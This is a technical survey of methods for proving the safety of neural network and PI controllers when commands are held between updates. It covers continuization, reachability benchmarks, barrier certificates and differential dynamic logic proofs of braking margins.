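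The vehicle starts near the point (8, 8) at a speed of about 2 and has to reach the origin without hitting a circular obstacle of radius 2.4 around (4, 4). With the starting box split into 16 pieces, the hybrid and local variants gave enclosures of similar size, both much smaller than the global ones. The hybrid variant, which evaluates the existing bounds on each side, took about as long as the global one, while the local variant took much longer. This fits the number of calls to CROWN, which is one per integration step for the global and hybrid variants and one per state variable for the local variant.

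To save more time, Jafarpour and colleagues also divide the pieces into smaller parts and reuse each piece's linear bounds for all its parts throughout a 0.25-second step. Under continuous feedback, this is sound only while the parts stay inside the piece, a condition the journal paper states. At a speed of 2, the vehicle travels 0.5 units in one step, but the whole starting box is 0.2 units wide. The bounds may therefore no longer apply by the end of the step, and the finer enclosures could miss some states.

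The second test, on a linear quadrotor model with six state variables, links the analysis of continuous feedback to that of discrete-time systems. Jafarpour and colleagues show that solving the embedding system for a linear plant with small enough Euler steps gives exactly the same boxes as a 2021 method by Everett and colleagues for discrete-time systems. With steps of 0.1 seconds, equal to the quadrotor's control period, the boxes were very similar to those Everett and colleagues had published.

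This happens because an Euler step holds the rate of change constant, and with it the network's output. An Euler step under continuous feedback is therefore the same calculation as an Euler step for a held controller whose period equals the step. In the one-variable loop with h = 0.1, both multiply the state by 0.8, while the exact factors are 0.790 with the hold and 0.819 without it. An analysis that takes one Euler step per control period thus gives the same inexact result for both models.

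### Who was first

The conference paper by Jafarpour and colleagues treats continuous feedback for general nonlinear plants. It appeared a year before the 2024 taxiing analysis that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues presented as the first of its kind.

An even earlier proof appears in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018). It concerns a car that drives at constant speed and has to follow a straight path. The state is the car's distance from the path and its heading error, and a network with one hidden layer continuously adjusts the turn rate.

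Their proof uses a barrier certificate instead of a reachable set. This is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero, it is falling along the run through that state.

A run that starts safely would have to pass through B = 0 to reach an unsafe state, and the third condition prevents this. The proof therefore holds for all time, and no error accumulates from step to step.

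Tuncali and colleagues find B as follows:

1. They simulate runs from random starting states.
2. A linear program looks for a quadratic function W that is positive and falls along these runs.
3. The solver dReal searches for any state outside the starting set where W might not fall. If it finds one, a simulation from that state adds new constraints, and the linear program runs again.
4. Once dReal rules out such states, they choose a level ℓ for which the region W ≤ ℓ contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. dReal checks this too, and B is then W − ℓ.

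The simulations only suggest candidates, and the proof comes from dReal, which can handle the sines in the car's equations and the network's smooth activation functions. Tuncali and colleagues applied the method to networks with up to a thousand neurons. The search can end without finding a certificate, which leaves the system's safety undetermined.

Such a certificate does not automatically apply to a held controller. In the one-variable loop, B = x² − 2 proves that no run from [0.9, 1.1] leaves [−2, 2] under continuous feedback. With a hold of 0.8 seconds, a run from 1 goes to −1.45 and then to 2.11.

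Tuncali and colleagues also called their work a first attempt, in their case at verifying closed-loop models of autonomous systems. The taxiing study's claim is too broad, but the study did analyse a more difficult network, which reads camera images. In principle, the embedding method could handle that network too, if a verifier could bound the image generator and controller together tightly enough at every integration step.

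### Six benchmarks without the hold

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition in which immrax took part. All other participants, that year and earlier, had analysed controllers with the hold. Immrax supports only continuous feedback, so its developers removed the hold from every benchmark they tried.

For the car-following problem, Immrax uses boxes whose sides move as described above. For the other problems it uses polytopes, whose flat faces can be at any angle, so they can fit a rotated or sheared set of states more closely than an upright box. As in the tool by Shen and Chou, CROWN supplies parallel upper and lower bounds on the network.

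The table gives the 2026 results from Sasaki and colleagues for the six problem instances that immrax reports. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified all six with the hold. The numbers under the tools are run times in seconds.

| Problem | Control period | Verdict without the hold | immrax | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 0.1 s | verified | 0.12 | 3.18 | 2.92 | 0.49 |
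| Cart with rotating arm, tanh output | 0.5 s | verified | 0.04 | 2.36 | 5.85 | 0.12 |
| Cart with rotating arm, sigmoid network | 0.5 s | verified | 0.04 | 4.73 | 7.05 | 0.15 |
| Robot navigation, robust network | 0.2 s | verified | 32.6 | 2.27 | 22.5 | 7.58 |
| Single pendulum | 0.05 s | falsified | 0.03 | 4.08 | 0.65 | 4.14 |
| Attitude control | 0.1 s | contradictory | 0.92 | 5.23 | 3.24 | 7.18 |

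In the first four instances, the loops with and without the hold both meet the requirement, but their runs may still differ considerably.

The length of the control period does not predict which verdicts change when the hold is removed. The cart's networks update only ten times in the five seconds the cart has to reach its target, yet removing the hold does not change the verdict. The pendulum's verdict changes even though its control period is the shortest of the six benchmarks. A verdict depends on how much margin the requirement allows, as well as on how much the system's behaviour differs with and without the hold.

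### The pendulum

The pendulum is a ball on a rod, with a motor at the pivot. In the benchmark's units, its angle θ from the upright position obeys

d²θ/dt² = 2 sin θ + 8T,

where the network sets the torque T. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians, or about 57 to 67 degrees, and is at rest or moving away from upright at up to 0.2 radians per second. Between 0.5 and 1 second after the start, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian.

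The worst starting state is probably the corner with the largest angle and the highest outward speed. From there, the controller has half a second to overcome gravity, stop the outward motion and bring the pendulum back by 0.175 radians. Three tools proved in 2026 that the held controller succeeds from every allowed starting state. JuliaReach split the starting set into 12 boxes. NNV also verified the held controller in the 2025 competition, after dividing the starting set into 1,400 pieces.

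Sasaki and colleagues show a simulated run under continuous feedback, starting from the same corner, that has not entered the permitted range after 0.5 seconds. Because this is a simulated run and not an over-approximation, it shows that the two loops themselves behave differently. This is probably because the held torque is computed from an earlier state and pushes the pendulum back harder, as in the one-variable loop.

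This evidence is strong but not a formal proof. A simulation has small numerical errors, and the reports do not give the margin by which the run misses the requirement. They also do not include immrax's simulation of the same run with the hold restored, a simple test that would rule out other differences, such as an error in how one of the tools reads the network.

If the result is correct, updating this controller more often, as a faster computer would allow, could make it fail. Held runs approach the continuous run as the control period shrinks. If the continuous run misses the permitted range at 0.5 seconds, held runs from the same state must also miss it once the period is short enough. The proofs at 20 updates per second therefore do not cover higher rates.

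The pendulum also counts against the claim that continuous feedback is the most accurate model. When a computer updates the torque every 0.05 seconds, the continuous model gives the wrong result and would lead a designer to reject a working controller.

### Contradictory results for attitude control

In the attitude control problem, a network applies torques to a rotating body and updates them every 0.1 seconds. Six state variables describe the body's orientation and rotation. For three seconds, the state must avoid an unsafe region defined by a range for each variable.

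The 2026 report's table of immrax results lists this problem as falsified, but the text states that immrax verified it, and the closing discussion includes it among the problems whose outcome changes without the hold. The 2025 report contains the same contradiction. It also states that immrax found a counterexample, but it shows no simulated run entering the unsafe region, although it shows one for the pendulum's failure.

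The wording of the benchmark may have contributed. It describes a region that the system must avoid, but then gives the aim as showing that this requirement is violated. The tools that kept the hold nevertheless proved that the system avoids the region. Based on the existing reports, the immrax result is not evidence for or against a difference between the two loops.

### What the run times can and cannot tell

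On the car-following problem, immrax was 4 to 26 times as fast as the other tools, and on the two cart problems it was roughly 3 to 160 times as fast. On robot navigation it was the slowest, taking 14 times as long as CORA and about 1.5 times as long as CROWN-Reach.

The difference on the navigation problem comes partly from how finely each tool split the starting set. Immrax needed 225 pieces and averaged about 0.15 seconds on each, while CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces at about 0.9 seconds each. Immrax apparently needed more pieces because its enclosures were less precise.

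These times do not measure how much the hold helps or hinders a proof. Removing the hold changes the system under analysis, and immrax also represents sets differently from the other tools. The tools are written in different programming languages, which Sasaki and colleagues warn must be taken into account. Even the same tool's times vary from year to year on the same hardware. immrax took 0.066 seconds on the car-following problem in 2025 and 0.12 seconds in 2026, while its time on robot navigation fell from 42 to 33 seconds.

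The choice of network can matter more than whether the analysis includes the hold. The navigation benchmark includes a second network for the same robot, trained in the standard way instead of for robustness. With the hold in place for both, CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the standard network and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. There is no reported Immrax result for the standard network.

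The choice of problems also limits the comparison. CORA lists results for 23 instances and immrax for six, and it is unclear from the reports whether immrax failed on the others or its developers did not try them. The tools that kept the hold solved all six, so the competition contains no example of a problem that could be proved only by removing the hold. CartPole, with its 500 updates, would be the strongest candidate, but immrax has no result for it.

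A clearer test would be to run one tool on the same problem with and without the hold. A tool based on Taylor models could do this because it can treat the control either as constant during each period or as a function of the changing state. Repeating the analysis with control periods of different lengths would show separately how the system's behaviour changes and how much harder the proof becomes.

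## A quadcopter rate controller: replacing the hold by a bounded disturbance

Continuization extends the analysis of continuous feedback to held controllers. It treats the held control as continuous feedback plus an error, bounds the error, and analyses the continuous loop under every disturbance within that bound. Bak and Johnson (2015), in *Periodically-Scheduled Controller Analysis Using Hybrid Systems Reachability and Continuization*, developed the method for software controllers and applied it to the yaw damper of a jet aircraft. Gaukler (2020), in *Analysis of Real-Time Control Systems using First-Order Continuization*, corrected some details and tested an extended version on a quadcopter. Gaukler tested only linear controllers, but most of the theory also applies to neural networks.

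### The controller and its many jumps

The quadcopter's controller measures how fast the aircraft rotates about one axis and applies a torque to stop the rotation. It is a PI controller, so the torque depends on both the current rotation rate (the proportional part) and the rate accumulated over time (the integral part). The example comes from *Worst-Case Analysis of Digital Control Loops with Uncertain Input/Output Timing* (Gaukler and Ulbrich, 2019), a benchmark for loops in which the times of measurement and output vary.

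The control period is 0.01 seconds. According to Gaukler, the loop's behaviour at this period differs by about 20% from that under continuous control. (The published constants do not fit this description. With them, a held proportional controller would multiply the rotation rate by about −3 in every period, so one of the constants is probably a misprint.)

General-purpose reachability tools treat each update of a held controller as a jump. Forets, Freire and Schilling (2020) explain in *Efficient reachability analysis of parametric linear hybrid systems with time-triggered transitions* that jumps usually force a tool to convert its sets into another representation and back, which takes time and loses precision. Bak and Johnson found that the tools perform poorly because there are many jumps and the exact time of each is uncertain.

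### Writing the hold as an error

Let w be the difference between the held control and the control that continuous feedback would apply at the same moment:

w(t) = N(x(kh)) − N(x(t)).

The held loop is then exactly dx/dt = f(x, N(x) + w). The error w is zero at every sampling instant and then grows only as fast as the control law's output changes along the run. Its size is therefore at most the control period times the maximum rate of that change.

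Continuization keeps only this bound on w. The new system allows w to take any value within the bound at any time, so its runs include every run of the held loop. If all runs of the new system are safe, the held controller is safe too. The new system has no jumps, so a tool for continuous systems can analyse it.

The runs also include the case w = 0, which is the loop under continuous feedback. Continuization can therefore prove only requirements that the continuous loop also meets. If the competition's pendulum controller succeeds only because of the hold, as the simulation suggests, continuization could not verify it.

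### A bound that depends on itself

The bound on w is circular in the same way as the bounds in the taxiing study, because it depends on the reachable states, which depend on w.

Gaukler shows that one cannot avoid the circularity by assuming that all reachable states lie in some set X, computing a reachable set Y on that assumption, and accepting the result if Y lies inside X. If the state stays in X, then "the state is somewhere in X" is a valid, though very crude, description of the system. The reachable set of that description is X itself, so the check succeeds for every system and every X that contains the starting states. It would therefore "prove" that a state obeying dx/dt = x and starting at 1 never exceeds 2, although it does so after 0.69 seconds.

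Gaukler's theorem adds a buffer of any positive width ε around X. The simplified system must allow every velocity of the true system at all states in X and in the buffer. It must also have the same starting states and jumps. If its reachable set Y lies inside X, the true reachable set lies inside Y.

The proof relies on the state being unable to skip over the buffer between jumps. Suppose a true run leaves X. Just after leaving, it is at a point in the buffer. The simplified system allows the whole run up to that point, so the point belongs to Y, which contradicts Y lying inside X. The crude description "somewhere in X" no longer works, because a description that is valid in the buffer must allow runs to enter the buffer, and Y would then extend beyond X.

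The buffer can be tiny (Gaukler's experiments use 10⁻¹⁰), but it cannot be zero. In Gaukler's example, the true system is dx/dt = 1, starting at zero, with X = [−1, 1]. The simplified system moves at +1 for x ≤ 1 and at −1 for x > 1, so it matches the true system everywhere in X. When its state reaches 1, the solution can't continue, for the same reason that a controller with a jump may have no ordinary solution under continuous feedback. Its reachable set is therefore [0, 1], which lies inside X, while the true state grows forever. The containment check in the taxiing study relies on the same theorem, so the computed states there must not touch the edge of the box.

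In continuization, the guess consists of a set of plant states and a range for w, and the analysis has to confirm both. The range of w must come from the disturbed system, although one lemma in Bak and Johnson's 2015 paper suggests taking it from the undisturbed continuous loop. Gaukler's counterexample is dx/dt = 3u with u = −x, where x starts at 1 and u is updated once per second. Under continuous feedback, the state decays to zero and the control never changes faster than 3 per second. The lemma would therefore put w between −3 and 0, and the state between −3 and 1. But the held loop multiplies the state by −2 every second, so the state is 4 after two seconds. Gaukler regards the lemma's wording as a slip, because the paper's examples take the range from the disturbed system.

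### How long a period the method can handle

The one-variable loop dx/dt = x + u with u = −3x shows how much the method gives away. (The calculations for this loop are the author's own.) If x_k is the last sample, the error is w = 3(x − x_k), and the loop becomes

dx/dt = −2x + w.

Suppose that the magnitude of x is at most X and that of w at most W. The error changes at the rate 3(−2x + w), so its speed is at most 3(2X + W). It starts each period at zero, so after h seconds it is at most 3h(2X + W). The smallest bound that confirms itself satisfies

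W = 3h(2X + W), which gives W = 6hX/(1 − 3h).

The analysis must also confirm X. A disturbance of size W can hold the state as far as W/2 from zero, so W/2 must not exceed X. This condition is met only for periods up to 1/6 of a second, or slightly less with the buffer, whereas the real held loop is stable for periods up to about 0.69 seconds.

Six updates a second are still far fewer than the 2,000 that the general stability theorem required for the same loop. The analysis is nevertheless conservative, for two reasons. First, the bound on w is too large, because it assumes that w changes at its maximum rate throughout the period. With the exact size of the error, 6(e^h − 1)X, the check would succeed for periods up to 0.29 seconds. Second, the analysis doesn't use the direction of w. The real error pushes the state towards zero, but the disturbance may also push it away.

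Gaukler conjectures that this method can never prove the stability of some stable held loops, especially those that behave very differently from the continuous loop. The one-variable loop is such a case when its period is between 0.17 and 0.69 seconds. Tracking separate upper and lower bounds for x and w, instead of only their magnitudes, gives tighter sets but the same limit of 1/6.

A tool can bound W without solving the equation for it. Gaukler's program starts with zero error, computes the resulting range and doubles it. It then checks whether the range computed from the doubled one fits inside it, for up to five rounds. With h = 0.1 and starting states up to 1.1, the first round gives 0.66. The program then tries 1.32 and obtains 1.06, which is smaller, so the check succeeds. A final run with 1.06 tightens the bound to 0.98, close to the smallest possible value of 0.94.

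Even with the smallest bound, the analysis can only show that the state eventually stays within about 0.47 of zero, although the real state converges to zero, because W remains constant while the real error shrinks with the state. Bak and Johnson address this by restarting the analysis later with a smaller bound. Restarting from states within 0.47 of zero gives W = 0.40 and shows that the state eventually stays within 0.20 of zero. Each further restart reduces this distance by the same factor, so repeated restarts prove that the state converges to zero.

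### The quadcopter experiments

The method described so far works for controllers whose output depends only on the latest measurement. Gaukler found that it fails for controllers with memory, although Bak and Johnson's theorem appears to allow them. For example, a controller with an integral part adds a term to a running sum at each update. If this update ran infinitely often, the sum would grow infinitely fast, so the held controller has no continuous counterpart of the required kind.

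Gaukler's extension, first-order continuization, draws a straight line between successive values of the controller's memory, approximates this line by a differential equation, and treats the remaining difference as the disturbance. Gaukler tested the extension on three simplified versions of the quadcopter controller, which all omitted the original's one-period processing delay. The analysis used the reachability tool SpaceEx and covered half a second.

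| Controller | Control period | SpaceEx on the held loop | After continuization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held integral part, continuous proportional part | 0.003 s | computed set diverges | useful bounds |
| Held integral part, held and smoothed proportional part | 0.001 s | no result after ten hours | useful bounds |
| Plain PI controller | 0.001 s | not reported | no valid error bound |

In the first two cases, simulations indicate that the held loop is stable, so the computed set diverges because the tool is imprecise. After the conversion, SpaceEx computed sets only slightly larger than the range of the simulated runs, apart from the same kind of leftover uncertainty as in the one-variable loop. These results are not strict proofs, because SpaceEx does not fully account for rounding errors in this mode.

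For the controller with a continuous proportional part, the bounds grow with the period, and the method starts to fail near 0.01 seconds, the period of the original quadcopter controller. The plain PI controller fails even at a tenth of that period. Gaukler suspects that this is because the controller stores the latest measurement, which completely replaces the previous one at each update.

A short calculation supports this explanation. The straight line covers the difference between two measurements within one period, so its speed is that difference divided by h. The error bound is h times this speed, so h cancels. In an interval calculation, the resulting error range is always wider than the assumed one, so no period is short enough. Smoothing avoids the problem because the stored value moves only about 1% of the way to the new measurement at each update. Gaukler suggests using the original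 method for the proportional part and the extension for the integral part, but leaves this as an open question.

Such controllers can also be analysed without continuization. Forets and colleagues studied an electromechanical car brake with a PI controller. Their analysis kept the jumps and took less than a minute, whereas an earlier one had taken twelve hours. Because the updates depend only on a clock, the tool can determine in advance which parts of the reachable set each jump affects. The method also handles updates that come slightly before or after each clock tick, although Gaukler expected its advantage to disappear when the timing is uncertain. However, it requires a linear plant and linear updates, which excludes most neural networks.

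### Irregular and missed updates

The bound on w depends on the time since the last update, not on when the next one will come. A proof for a period h therefore covers every schedule, regular or not, in which successive updates are at most h apart. Bak and Johnson used this property in 2015 to handle uncertain periods and skipped updates.

In the one-variable loop, for example, a controller that normally updates every 0.05 seconds can miss any two updates in a row, because the resulting gap of 0.15 seconds is still below 1/6 of a second. *Robust Global Stabilizability by Means of Sampled-Data Control with Positive Sampling Rate* (2007) makes the same argument for stability. A controller that tolerates gaps at least twice the normal length also tolerates a missed measurement.

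Checking each possible period separately would not be enough, because a loop with several state variables can be stable at two fixed periods but unstable when it alternates between them.

When the controller's outputs arrive late, the bound must allow for a longer delay. In the model by Clavière and colleagues, the measurement behind a command can be up to 2h old. Replacing h with 2h in the bound lowers the limit on h for the one-variable loop to 1/12 of a second, or about 0.08 seconds. The actual loop with this delay is stable for h up to 0.29 seconds.

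The timing is more complicated if each sensor and actuator has its own delay. Gaukler's doctoral thesis, *Safety Verification of Real-Time Control Systems with Flexible Timing* (2023), notes that most existing methods allow only two uncertain times, one for all sensors and one for all actuators. It outlines how first-order continuization could handle more, but its experiment with the method assumes ideal timing.

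The error also depends on what the system does after a missed deadline. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) describes two common policies: keep the last control or set the control to zero. Continuization suits the first. Under the second, the error is as large as the entire control output, and a shorter period does not reduce it. In the one-variable loop, w could then reach 3X, but the check allows at most 2X.

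Continuization can also be too conservative when a controller rarely misses deadlines. Engineers often specify that a controller must meet at least m of any k consecutive deadlines. If it must meet eight of any ten, it can miss two in a row, so the bound on w must cover a gap of three periods. The analysis then allows an error of that size all the time, although most gaps last only one period. Xu and colleagues instead use a finite automaton that accepts exactly the permitted sequences of met and missed deadlines. *SAW* (2020) presents a tool that verifies nonlinear systems under such rules for unlimited time, without assuming a Lipschitz bound or exponential convergence.

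### What changes with a neural network

Gaukler's theorem for controllers without memory requires the control law to be differentiable. ReLU networks are not differentiable at their kinks, but a Lipschitz constant L_N can replace the derivative. If the state moves at a speed of at most α, then w is at most L_N·α·h.

*Reach-avoid Analysis for Sampled-data Systems with Measurement Uncertainties* proves a bound of this kind for any Lipschitz controller. It also allows each measurement to be wrong by up to ε, and it uses the fact that an actuator has limited strength. If the control can never exceed ū in magnitude, then

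|w| ≤ min{L_N·(αh + ε), 2ū}.

In one of the paper's examples, a controller balances a pendulum and updates every 0.003 seconds. With a Lipschitz constant of 4.47, a top speed of 3.60 and a measurement error of 0.001, the bound on w is about 0.053, while the control can reach 2.6. The paper's example controllers are simple formulas, but the same proof of the bound would work for a network.

As in the bound by Niu and colleagues, α is the top speed over all allowed states and controls, so it does not depend on w. This removes part of the circularity, but α can be larger than necessary. In the one-variable loop, states up to X and controls up to 3X give α = 4X and W = 12hX. For h = 0.1, W is 1.2X instead of 0.86X. The longest period that passes the check is still 1/6 of a second, because the two bounds are equal at that period.

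For a network, this approach depends heavily on finding a small enough Lipschitz constant. In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) point to LipSDP, an optimisation method that computes tight upper bounds on the constant from the slopes of the activation functions, and to training methods that keep the constant small. If the control jumps, as in ACAS Xu, no Lipschitz constant exists, and near a decision boundary w can be as large as the difference between two advisories, however short the period is.

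An analysis can also avoid the Lipschitz constant by treating the hold as a measurement error. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) writes the held control as the controller's response to x + e, where e is the last sampled state minus the current state x. For a network N, a verifier could then bound the output of N over all states the plant may have been in since the last update. This can give a tighter bound than a single Lipschitz constant, which has to cover the steepest part of the network.

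The tools for such a proof largely exist. For example, the box method by Jafarpour and colleagues already analyses continuous feedback from a network with a bounded disturbance. But there appears to be no published proof that combines continuization with a neural network controller, although Bak worked on both continuization and the taxiing study by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues.

The closest result for neural networks is by Ma and colleagues, who prove stability for controllers that determine their own update times. In one version, the system checks the state at regular intervals and runs the network only when the state has moved far enough from the last transmitted one. In the other, it computes the time of the next update in advance. For both versions, they find an ellipsoid of starting states from which the system converges to its target, and they trade off making this ellipsoid larger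 against running the network less often. They test the method on an inverted pendulum.

That work leaves a different problem open than the taxiing study does. Its plant is a discrete-time linear model with some uncertainty, so the proof does not cover the motion between steps. It also concerns gaps between updates that the controller chooses because they are harmless, whereas an overloaded computer or a slow network can delay an update at the worst moment.

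## A car proved safe by hand: the extra margin a held controller needs

Some systems are simple enough to prove safe with a formula instead of computed sets. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no permitted command can break, so it covers unlimited time, as a barrier certificate does. For a car approaching an obstacle, the formula also gives the exact extra distance a held controller needs.

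### The braking condition

The car has speed v and is at distance d from the obstacle. It can accelerate at A or brake at b. Braking to a stop takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the car can still stop in time if

v² ≤ 2bd.

A controller that reacted instantly could accelerate until the two sides were equal and then brake. To see what a hold changes, consider the reserve 2bd − v². Under braking, d falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate b, so the reserve changes at the rate −2bv + 2bv = 0 and stays constant. Under acceleration, it falls at the rate 2(A + b) times the current speed. If the car accelerates for e seconds from speed v, it covers ve + Ae²/2 metres, so the reserve falls by (A + b)(Ae² + 2ev). A controller that may have to hold its decision for e seconds can therefore accelerate only if

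2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Ae² + 2ev).

The reserve then stays at or above zero throughout the period, and the car can still brake at the next update. The margin can't be any smaller, because if the condition fails and the car accelerates for the full e seconds, it can no longer stop in time.

With v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s² and b = 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 metres to stop. A hold of one second adds 28 metres, of which 21 are the distance travelled before the next update and 7 are the longer braking distance from 22 m/s. The last column of the table shows what happens if a held controller wrongly uses the instant-reaction condition and decides to accelerate when it is only just over 33.3 metres away. (The calculations for this car are the author's own.)

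| Hold (seconds) | Extra distance needed (metres) | Impact speed without it (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.7 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 28 | 18.3 |

The same formula applies to every e, so proving safety is no harder with faster control, unlike in the grid analysis of the image-based braking system. The formula also covers irregular updates, as long as successive updates are at most e seconds apart. If computing time delays each command until one period after its measurement, as in the model by Clavière and colleagues, 2e replaces e, and the margin for a one-second period grows from 28 to 59 metres.

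### Two models of the same car

Proofs of this kind can be written in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that combine commands with differential equations. The proof assistant KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X check each step. In *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) use the logic to model a car that must stop at a stop sign. An event-triggered controller acts at the exact moment of some event, here when the car reaches its last chance to brake. A time-triggered controller acts after a limited time, whatever the car is doing.

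| | Event-triggered | Time-triggered |
|---|---|---|
| The car may accelerate if | v² < 2bd | 2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Ae² + 2ev) |
| The controller acts again at the latest | when v² = 2bd | after e seconds |

The time-triggered controller is a held controller whose period may vary. The event-triggered controller also keeps its command constant between decisions but, like continuous feedback, assumes that the state is monitored at every instant.

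That assumption makes the event-triggered proof very short. While the car accelerates, the model interrupts the motion at v² = 2bd. The controller is not allowed to accelerate there, and braking keeps the reserve constant. The proof therefore requires no calculation of how far the car travels between two decisions.

Such a model could easily make the proof meaningless. If the model did not allow motion beyond v² = 2bd, even a controller that never braked would count as safe. Quesel and colleagues therefore include a second version of the motion for states at or beyond the limit. A bad controller can then drive the car past the limit, so its safety proof fails.

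According to Loos and Platzer (2016), in *Differential Refinement Logic*, event-triggered systems are much easier to verify than time-triggered ones, but building one exactly would require continuous sensing, so "only time-triggered systems are implementable". *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (2024) calls event-triggered systems "easier to verify but less realistic". In *Reactions & Delays*, Platzer (2018) writes that time-triggered models can be easier to develop, but the reaction delays complicate both the control logic and the safety argument.

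Adding a clock to an event-triggered controller is not enough to make it safe. Platzer gives the example of a ping-pong ball that must stay below a height of 5, with a paddle that can hit it between heights 4 and 5. If the controller may wait up to one time unit between checks, a fast ball can pass through this zone unnoticed.

### Carrying the easy proof over

Loos and Platzer reused the event-triggered proof for the time-triggered system. Their logic can express that one system refines another, which means that the second can reach every state the first can. If the time-triggered car refines the event-triggered car, and the event-triggered car never hits the obstacle, then neither does the time-triggered one.

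They proved the refinement once for a general template with a normal mode and an emergency mode. For a particular system, three conditions remain. For the car, they are:

1. Whenever the time-triggered controller may accelerate, the event-triggered controller may accelerate too. This is true because the time-triggered condition is stricter.
2. Braking for up to e seconds preserves v² ≤ 2bd. This is true because the reserve stays constant.
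3. Accelerating for up to e seconds, when the controller permits it, also preserves v² ≤ 2bd. This is the calculation that produced the margin.

The hold thus adds one substantial calculation to the proof. All three conditions are statements about real numbers that contain no differential equations, and algorithms can decide whether any such statement is true.

The template assumes that the event itself is an invariant. "Brake 10 feet before the stop sign" doesn't qualify, because the car passes that mark while braking and may be going too fast to stop. The template also needs an explicit solution of the plant's equation and a single fixed emergency command.

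Loos and Platzer tested the approach on an adaptive cruise control system for two cars in one lane. An earlier direct proof of the time-triggered system had taken 656 manual steps, while the proof of the event-triggered system took only 4. With the refinement, the time-triggered proof took 133 steps: the same 4, plus 50 for the reusable template and 79 for the third condition. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they simplified the system to fit the template. For example, their cars brake at exactly one rate, whereas the original allowed a range.

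Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, turn the transfer into four successive changes to the program, each of which KeYmaera X checks:

1. Remove the motion beyond the limit.
2. Add a clock.
3. Make the condition for accelerating stricter.
4. Replace the interruption at the limit by one after at most e seconds.

The last change is the most difficult, because the proof must show that the car stays within the limit for the whole period. For constant acceleration and braking, the stricter condition is the braking formula above.

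As with continuization, this approach works only if the model without delay is safe. The controller must also brake early enough to allow for the hold.

### Replacing the hand-written rule with a network

The proof does not require the controller to choose only between A and −b. For any constant acceleration a between them, the same calculation gives the condition

(a + b)(ae² + 2ev) ≤ 2bd − v²,

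provided that the car doesn't stop before the next update. At 20 m/s and 50 metres from the obstacle, a controller with a hold of 0.1 seconds may still choose full acceleration. With a hold of one second, it must brake at 0.89 m/s² or more.

A neural network may choose the acceleration if it always respects this limit. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, build their method VerSAILLE on this idea. It has three steps:

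1. Prove in differential dynamic logic that a permissive control rule keeps the system safe. In their cruise control example, the controller must act at least every T seconds.
2. Derive from the rule a formula that specifies which commands are allowed in each state.
3. Use a network verifier to show that the network's command satisfies the formula in every state that satisfies the invariant.

They prove that the system with the network is then safe for unlimited time. The third step doesn't involve the plant's motion, because the first has already dealt with it. The analysis therefore doesn't pass sets between a plant tool and a network tool, and it doesn't lose the dependency between state and control from one period to the next.

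The formula is now the difficult part, because it contains terms such as v², while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote a second tool, Mosaic, that approximates the nonlinear conditions with linear pieces and passes these to an ordinary verifier. It then checks any apparent violation against the exact formula. For cruise control, Mosaic took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove each network safe or find all the regions where it breaks the rule.

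Their main test was VerticalCAS, the system that tells pilots how to climb or descend. These proofs have no time limit, whereas the competition results covered ten seconds. They assume that the intruder flies level and leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory. There are eight networks, each for a different previous advisory, and only those for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The other six each violated the rule in 5,259 to 49,428 regions of their input space. In one example, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network's output is an advisory to descend instead, and the aircraft are dangerously close six seconds later.

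According to Prebet and Platzer, the control rule for VerticalCAS, unlike the car's, accepts an advisory only if following it would remain safe without any further advisory, so the proof needs no limit on the time between updates. In the car, braking remains safe however long it is held, but acceleration does not, so only acceleration needs the margin.

A network that breaks the rule in some state does not always cause an accident, because it may never bring the system into that state. The method also needs a proved control rule to start from. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU neurons, far fewer than networks that process camera images typically have.

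### Margins for other systems

Barrier functions, which are similar to the barrier certificates described earlier, extend the car's reserve to other plants. For the car, B = v² − 2bd, and the safe states are those with B ≤ 0. Under continuous feedback, the state stays safe if B never rises faster than α(−B), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This condition lets B rise quickly deep inside the safe set but not at all on the boundary.

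With a hold, a controller can check this condition only at the samples, and the rate at which B rises can change before the next one. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, therefore require the rate at each sample to be at most α(−B) minus a margin. They compare four ways of calculating the margin:

- The exponential method, from earlier work, bounds the state's movement with Grönwall's inequality and multiplies it by Lipschitz constants.
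- The top-speed method replaces that bound by the highest speed times the period.
- The worst-change method looks for the largest change in the condition itself over all states reachable within a period.
- The second-derivative method extrapolates B in a straight line and allows only for how far its true course can bend away from that line.

The margin also makes part of the safe set hard to use, because B is not allowed to rise in a strip next to the boundary. The table gives the narrowest strip each method can achieve, in units of B, when one margin has to cover the whole safe set. The unicycle must drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 10, and the spacecraft must turn without pointing an instrument within 36 degrees of the sun.

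| Method | Unicycle, 0.1 s | Unicycle, 0.01 s | Spacecraft, 0.1 s | Spacecraft, 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 9.8 | 0.23 |
| Top speed | 0.54 | 0.054 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Worst change | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.81 | 0.082 |
| Second derivative | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

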